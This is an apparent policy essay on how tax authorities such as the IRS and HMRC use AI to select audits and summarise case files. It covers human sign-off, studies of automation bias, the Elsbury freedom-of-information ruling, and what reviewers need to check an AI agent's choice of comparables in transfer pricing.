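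These rights help the distributor contest the 20 million, because it can challenge the comparables in court whether a person or an AI tool chose them. They do little to help it challenge the authority's decision to audit it. Since *Greenberg's Express* (1974), the US Tax Court has generally declined to examine the IRS's motives or procedures before the formal notice. The court decides what tax the company owes, so the risk score would rarely come up.

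*HMRC Ordered to Disclose AI Use in R&D Tax Claims* (2025) reports that a tribunal ordered HMRC to say, in response to a freedom of information request, whether it used AI to assess claims for research tax relief. A company could use such a request to learn that a tool exists, but probably not how the tool scored its own return.

### Two governments with two models

When the distributor's country and the sister company's country negotiate over double taxation, their tax treaty leaves the matter to officials on each side. It usually requires them to try to agree but does not require them to reach an agreement. The company can submit evidence but normally does not take part in the negotiations. Treaties do not regulate how either government calculates its figure, so each may use its own model.

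Suppose the tax authorities in a distributor's country and its sister company's country start from the same seven comparable companies. The distributor's country uses software that rejects the two least profitable ones and calculates an adjustment of 25 million. The sister company's country uses software that rejects the two most profitable ones and calculates 15 million. Both programs might be consistent and well documented, but each could have learned from its own country's past cases, in which officials tended to favour that country. Running the programs again would not settle the disagreement, so the negotiators have to discuss which companies resemble the distributor. They can do so only if each side can explain why its software rejected a company.

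Some treaties send deadlocked cases to arbitration, and in one version the panel must choose one of the two governments' figures. If the distributor's country proposes 25 million in taxable profit, the other country proposes 15 million, and the panel thinks 18 million is right, the panel will choose 15 million because it is closer. It would have chosen 20 million if the distributor's country had proposed that instead. An official who submits the model's highest defensible number could therefore lose 5 million of taxable profit compared with one who submits what an outsider would find reasonable.

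### Should the law reserve audit selection too?

The usual argument for letting software select audits is that selection doesn't determine how much tax a company owes. Officials only ask questions in an audit, and the company can contest any adjustment that follows. People are not obviously better at choosing, either, since IRS employees picked different issues when reviewing the same individual tax returns. Nathwani also points out that if officials thoroughly redo every AI decision, the authority pays for the same work twice and loses the consistency it wanted from the software.

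An audit can take a company years of work even if it ends without a change, and courts seldom review the decision to open one. An appeal can correct a wrong adjustment, but the company cannot recover the time it spent on an unnecessary audit. That is a reason to have an official approve each audit before it opens, even though opening an audit has smaller legal consequences than issuing an assessment.

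For multinationals, such a rule would add little work. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups, the tool flagged 150, and each audit took 2,000 hours. If an official spent a 40-hour week reviewing each flagged group, the reviews would add 6,000 hours to 300,000 hours of audits, or 2%. Sparing just three of the 90 innocent groups an audit would save as much time as the reviews took. The same rule would make less sense for millions of individual returns, where a check can take about as long as the audit.

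However, an official who reviews the 150 flagged groups never sees the other 850, 40 of which are shifting profit. Reviewing each of the 850 for a week would take another 34,000 hours, about 11% of the time spent on audits. Germany addresses this in less time by checking some cases at random and letting officials add others. A law that reserved only the decision to open an audit for officials would protect companies from false alarms, but no one would check the groups that the software didn't flag.

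## When an official signs off on an AI's work, who has decided?

Tax authorities already promise that people make the decisions. Asked about its research tax credit cases, HMRC said that a human opens, manages and decides enquiries, according to Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of 'cover-up' over staff's unauthorised use of AI*. An HMRC official quoted by TechRound made a weaker promise, that decisions would be "reviewed and signed off by a human" with the relevant tax expertise. An IRS official describing a new AI pilot said that "making judgments" would always be a human's job, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*.

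Signing off on a case can be very different from deciding it. Nathwani counts a decision as automated if software makes any part of it without human intervention, even when HMRC reviews the result afterwards. By that definition, an audit that begins with the Line Anomaly Recommender is partly an automated decision, although a human classifier may have then looked at the return. The IRS could also correctly call the same audit a human decision. The label matters less than whether the official had the information, time and authority to reach a different answer.

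### How a review becomes a formality

Officials can only review the cases that reach them. Of the 150 large partnership returns that reached IRS classifiers for tax year 2021, 79 went on to an audit and 71 did not. The classifiers may have influenced which returns were audited, although a shortage of auditors could also explain some of the 71. The classifiers had no say over the other 1,467 returns.

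The time an official spends on each case matters as much. In the invented country, reviewing the 150 flagged groups takes 6,000 hours if each gets a 40-hour week, but only 25 hours if each gets ten minutes. In ten minutes an official can read the group's name, its risk score and perhaps a page of ratios, yet the authority can still report that a human reviewed every case.

Officials also have reasons to agree with the tool. If an official clears a flagged group that later turns out to have shifted 200 million in profits, there is a record that the software was right, whereas hardly anyone will question an approved audit that finds nothing. In an office with too few auditors, officials can instead feel pressure to reject cases to keep the queue short.

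Often nobody writes down why an official disagreed with an AI tool. TIGTA recommended that the IRS compare the issues its model for individual returns suggests with the ones examiners pursue, and look for issues that examiners add and that regularly produce tax. This is feasible because examiners already list their adjustments by issue when they close a case. But the list does not include their reasons for dropping a suggestion, and there is no audit result for an issue that nobody pursued.

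An authority might try to show that its reviews are genuine by counting how often officials overrule the tool. This count is weak evidence on its own. Of the 150 flagged groups, 60 are shifting profit and 90 are not. The table compares an official who approves every flag with two who each overrule the tool on 51 groups. One picks the 51 at random. The other is good at the job, and correctly clears half of the innocent groups while wrongly clearing a tenth of the shifters.

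| Reviewer | Groups rejected | Audits | Shifters audited | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 150 | 60 | 60% |
| Rejects at random | 51 | 99 | about 40 | 60% |
| Rejects with skill | 51 | 99 | 54 | 45% |

The last two officials overrule the tool equally often, so the authority can tell them apart only by waiting for the audits to close or by auditing some of the groups that each official rejected.

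### Experiments on people who use algorithmic advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the best known experiments on civil servants. There were three, all in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, which is more reassuring than one might expect.

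The 904 participants in the second experiment did show a bias. They were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whatever the source of the advice. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this bias, possibly because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was in the news at the time.

These results are about whether the word "algorithm" gives advice extra authority. They do not show that officials ignore advice or catch its mistakes. Survey participants also don't have a queue, targets to meet or a hundred similar cases to judge in one day.

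A medical experiment suggests that even specialists can follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced rated about four-fifths of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and fewer than half when it was wrong. Transfer pricing has no test like a biopsy that can later settle who was right, so the same effect would be harder to notice there.

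People can catch a tool's errors when they have other information about the case. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child abuse hotline who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a fault made the system display some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those, even though overriding a recommendation needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had the details of each report as well as the score.

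The most relevant evidence on tax staff comes from an experiment in Senegal, described in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). Inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, and those they did carry out found much less evasion. These officials did not defer to the tool, and the results suggest they were right not to. Part of the gap may have arisen because inspectors searched less hard in cases they doubted. The algorithm also used simple rules and poor data, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on every large company's return in a rich country.

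### Green's argument against oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human review often do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. They rely on a person to recognise and correct an algorithm's errors. Research mostly suggests that people do this badly, so the policies don't provide the protection they are meant to. They also make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool, because the reviewer seems to make it safe, and front-line staff take the blame for errors that the tool's buyers or developers caused.

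He does not conclude that governments should remove the reviewer. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the tool went into use.

The hotline study partly answers Green, because it found reviewers doing what he doubts they can do. But it fits his proposal better than it fits the usual policy, since it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to collect. Another reply to Green is that reviewers do more than catch errors, since somebody has to answer the company's questions, hear its objections and explain the adjustment in court. Those duties do require a person, but an official who cannot explain the tool's choices is not much use for them either.

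Tax authorities can't publish every detail of a selection tool, but they could still publish the result of a test such as the one in the table above. Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable for audit selection, where the authority controls which cases the reviewer sees and eventually learns how many audits ended without a change.

### Officials who disagree with each other

The strongest argument for relying on software is that officials are inconsistent. The IRS employees who used to choose which issues to examine on individual returns made different choices on the same returns, though TIGTA does not say how much their choices differed.

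The adjustment proposed for a company in that position can depend on which official reviews its case. If three officials separately reviewed the headphone distributor's comparables, they might in good faith propose adjustments of 15 million, 20 million and 25 million. Software that applied one rule would at least treat the distributor and its competitors alike.

It would also treat them alike when the rule was wrong. The advantage is smaller for language models, which can summarise the same letter differently on two occasions.

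If two officials who review the same returns separately disagree about 30% of them, then an official disagreeing with the software on 30% of returns is no sign that the software is worse than a colleague. To interpret how often officials overrule the tool, an authority therefore first needs to have two officials review some of the same cases without seeing each other's answers.

### Hiding the score from the reviewer

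The IRS uses its Line Anomaly Recommender on mid-sized corporations. Classifiers do not see the tool's scores, which removes one reason to defer to it. A classifier who thinks the distributor's return looks normal does not have to justify disagreeing with a score.

But the classifier knows that a model designed to find unusual returns selected this one, and a person who expects problems will probably find a few. The design also withholds useful information. If the model flagged the distributor's cost of goods, a classifier who doesn't know this may spend an hour on rent and advertising. The IRS model for individual returns instead gives the examiner its top three issues, which saves time but makes the examiner more likely to start, and perhaps end, with those three.

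The IRS could test the hidden-score design by adding some returns the model didn't flag to the queue. Suppose a classifier receives 100 returns, 80 flagged by the model and 20 drawn at random from the rest, without being told which are which. If the classifier rates 40 of the 80 and two of the 20 as high risk, the classifier's ratings and the model's flags largely support each other. If the classifier rates 40 of the 80 and ten of the 20 as high risk, the rate is the same for both groups, so either the model is no better than chance or the classifier finds something wrong with half of any batch. The test requires 20 extra reviews, which would also let an official look at a few companies the model passed over.

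As a compromise, the classifier could record a view of the return before opening the model's score and its largest anomalies, then note whether they changed that view. This would take a little longer than either design, but it would produce the comparison between human and machine judgement that TIGTA asked for.

### An agent that builds the case

The IRS is testing an AI agent that would take over at a later stage of a case, after the agency's existing machine learning models have flagged an unusual return and other systems have compared it with more data. The agent is for possible tax fraud and identity theft, and so far isn't used on multinationals. Jim Clifford, who runs the agency's return integrity and compliance services, described it at a conference on 13 November 2026. He told FedScoop that he wants it to "review the response, summarize it, build a case, and hand it off" to an employee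 who makes the decision.

Clifford calls the work the agent would do "clerical, rote work", such as organising letters and reading the pages taxpayers send in. Employees can only read so fast, and a fraud unit with a large backlog could probably help honest taxpayers sooner if software did the sorting. There is no date for wider use, but he expects the tool to spread to other parts of the IRS if the pilot succeeds.

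| | Line Anomaly Recommender | Agent pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since 2021 | Pilot, described in November 2026 |
| Cases | Corporations with $10 million to $250 million of assets | Possible fraud and identity theft |
| The AI's part | Chooses which returns a classifier sees | Summarises the taxpayer's reply and assembles the file |
| What the official works from | The return, without the score | The file, perhaps with the original pages |
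| The mistake that is hardest to notice | A return that never arrives | A page that the summary leaves out |

An official who receives a risk score then reads the tax return it refers to, and can cite the return when disagreeing with the score. A summary can replace the document, and an official who reads only the summary has no way to know what in the document might contradict it.

Suppose the tax authority asks the headphone distributor why it earned only 1%. The distributor sends 400 pages, mostly contracts and accounts. One letter explains that a warehouse flooded that year and that 12 million of the distributor's 60 million in running costs went on the damage. An AI agent summarises the reply as "the company attributes its low margin to high operating costs", which is true but leaves out the flood. The official learns nothing new from it and proposes to add 20 million to the profit.

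If the official had read the letter and accepted the flood as a one-off, the distributor's profit without that cost would have been 17 million, or 3.4% of its sales. That is inside the middle range of 3 to 7%, so there would have been no adjustment. The agent made no factual error and recommended nothing. The official made every judgement in the case, but based on facts that the software had selected.

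Requiring a quotation and page number for each statement would not have helped here, because that catches statements the software invents, and the problem was a page the software did not mention. The agent also has to judge when a file is ready to hand over, which means judging that no more questions need to be asked.

Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, uses an invented taxpayer to illustrate a similar problem. The taxpayer sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer to prove her identity, but the software's summary mentions only "address documents". Thornhill notes that the IRS has not explained whether employees will receive the original pages, whether it will keep the summary and a record of the software version, or how anyone would detect an omission. The IRS also has not said whether it will tell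 taxpayers that software read their reply, or whether the pilot already involves real cases.

A multinational would be better protected than Thornhill's taxpayer. Its advisers would notice that the proposed adjustment ignored the flood, and IRS teams already ask a company to acknowledge the facts in writing when they expect a dispute. The greater danger is that the agent misses facts the company does not want noticed. If the agent had skipped an email showing that the sister company's ten employees never manage the brand, the company would have no reason to complain.

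HMRC has announced similar help for its own staff. *HMRC's plans for AI* (2025), by Cattell of the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, describes plans for generative AI that summarises case documents and answers caseworkers' questions. HMRC has also listed case management as a use for AI agents. Crowe expects compliance officers to use AI in enquiries to analyse a taxpayer's documents and flag discrepancies. Nothing public describes how a caseworker would find out what a summary had left out.

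### Missing records and missing staff

A reviewer relies on other people having tested the tool. The inspector general reviewed five high-impact IRS tools in September 2026 and found that two impact assessments and four sets of data-testing records were missing. According to ExecutiveGov, the other three assessments followed guidance from before the White House budget office changed its rules in April 2025. Public accounts do not name the five tools, so it is unclear whether they include the models for large businesses.

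IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use, which may well be true. But the checks were poorly documented because, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing baseline procedures" for them. An official who suspects that a return's score rests on a wrongly copied figure would therefore have little to consult.

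Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the budget office's rules, and they are supposed to stop using any high-impact AI that falls short. The IRS evidently kept its tools running. Its research office said that as of July it had received no guidance from the Treasury on carrying out the rules. The IRS had promised assessments of all its operating high-impact tools for November, but at the start of December there was no public word on whether it had finished them.

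The 2025 staff cuts also removed people who could do this work. Most of the 63 employees with AI duties who left the research office had designed, built or overseen AI projects, according to GAO, and the team that oversees AI across the agency lost most of its staff. The official in charge of AI in the IT department went on administrative leave, and three directors of research groups that support AI resigned. The IRS has since rehired some of those who left but has moved many of its AI specialists to other work.

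GAO found that the IRS had neither listed the AI skills it needs nor planned how to replace the ones it lost. The agency's short-term hiring plans focused on customer support and audit staff. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, after cutting more than a quarter of its workforce the year before, but its headcount stayed mostly unchanged.

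The staff losses may also weaken the tools. IRS officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff will carry out fewer audits, leaving less data on audit results for building and updating models. A new tax law would make this worse, because companies would change their behaviour just when the agency had few recent audits to learn from. An "AI-first" agency might then have weaker models and fewer staff able to notice the problem.

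### Elsbury and the right to know

Companies have trouble finding out whether an AI tool played any part in their case. Tom Elsbury, who runs a British firm specialising in research tax relief claims, asked HMRC in December 2023 how its team checking those claims used language models. Clients and advisers had shown him HMRC letters with American spellings and long dashes. Some were fluently argued but relied on facts that did not match the claim.

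According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could harm the collection of tax. It repeated this in May. In September it told the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, that its earlier answers had been wrong and that it should have refused to confirm or deny whether it held the information.

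HMRC argued that details of its methods would help people evade its checks. The Commissioner agreed, reasoning that uncertainty about HMRC's tools makes fraudsters less confident of success. Fraud in research claims is a concern because the relief can produce cash payments.

In August 2025 the tribunal sided with Elsbury. It found that HMRC had offered no evidence that confirming or denying would cause harm, and it compared the change of position to forcing "the genie back in its bottle". It also thought the secrecy was itself harmful. Claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 a year to 66,000, and the tribunal found it plausible that distrust was discouraging honest companies as much as checks were deterring dishonest ones. Elsbury had told the tribunal about small companies that paid back £5,000 to £10,000 of relief because answering HMRC's letters would have taken too much time and money.

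The ruling has limits. The Commissioner did not attend the hearing, so nobody challenged Elsbury's evidence, and American spellings are a poor test of who wrote a letter. Part of the reasoning is in a confidential annex, and other tribunals don't have to follow a First-tier decision. The ruling required HMRC to state whether it held each kind of information Elsbury had asked for, and then either supply it or refuse with reasons. This is narrower than the order to disclose AI use that Craggs (2025) describes in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*.

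HMRC answered that its research relief team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". Scottish Financial News cites unnamed sources as saying that some caseworkers used it anyway in 2023 and that HMRC disciplined a number of people for this in 2024. Elsbury called HMRC's reply "smoke and mirrors". HMRC maintained that it had not used generative AI for research relief claims and said that staff who misuse AI would face disciplinary action.

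If the sources are right, an official sent each of those letters, but a language model may have chosen the arguments. Neither HMRC's policy on approved tools nor the signature on a letter could have shown this. A multinational would face a more serious risk than a badly argued letter, because its transfer pricing file can contain contracts, forecasts and research plans that a caseworker should never paste into a public chatbot.

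The argument that disclosure helps avoiders is strong for a tool's scoring thresholds but weak for its existence. If a company learned that HMRC uses a language model to summarise replies, it could do almost nothing with the information beyond putting its most important point on the first page. The tribunal asks for evidence of a link between the disclosure and a real harm, which would allow HMRC to keep its thresholds secret but make it hard to withhold the fact that it uses such a tool.

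### What a checkable review needs

For the headphone distributor, the choice of comparables decides most of the case. Suppose an AI agent searched a commercial database, found 40 possible comparables, rejected 33, kept the seven with margins of 2 to 8%, and wrote up the adjustment of 20 million. An official who receives only the seven can confirm that the arithmetic is right, but can't check whether the other 33 should have been rejected.

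The official needs a list of the 33 rejected companies, with each company's margin, the reason for rejecting it, and the passage in its accounts that supports the reason. The OECD guidelines require that reason to be a defect in the comparison. Suppose two of the 33 are distributors, one that earned 0.5% and one that lost 1%, and the agent rejected both as "not representative". That phrase doesn't identify a defect, so the official puts them back. The median of the resulting nine companies is 4%, and the adjustment falls to 15 million.

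The software can recalculate the adjustment with each rejected company put back in turn, to show the official where to look first. Putting back a company with a 5% margin would change nothing, because the median would still be 5%. Even reading the accounts of all 33, at half an hour each, would take less than 17 hours, under 1% of a 2,000-hour audit.

The file should also list every document the distributor sent and mark the ones the summary did not use. The official would then see that the letter about the flood was unused and could open it. The authority could also send the distributor the factual part of the summary and ask for corrections before proposing an adjustment. This would reveal nothing about how the authority selects companies, because the distributor already knows it is under audit. To catch omitted documents that hurt the distributor's case, the authority would need a second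 official to read some of the original files without the agent's summary and compare the results.

The record should also name the official who made the decision. Elsbury told the tribunal that HMRC's small business unit put no official's name on its letters, and that several people dealt with the same claim, while larger companies had a named caseworker. The official in the distributor's case should record which rejections they examined, what they changed and where they disagreed with the agent, rather than just "reviewed and agreed". The entry might read that the official restored two distributors because the agent cited no defect in them, and cut the adjustment by 5 million.

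The authority then has to keep the entry, the agent's output and the software version until any appeal or negotiation with the sister company's country is over, by which time the official may have left. That is far longer than the IRS has to keep its AI logs.
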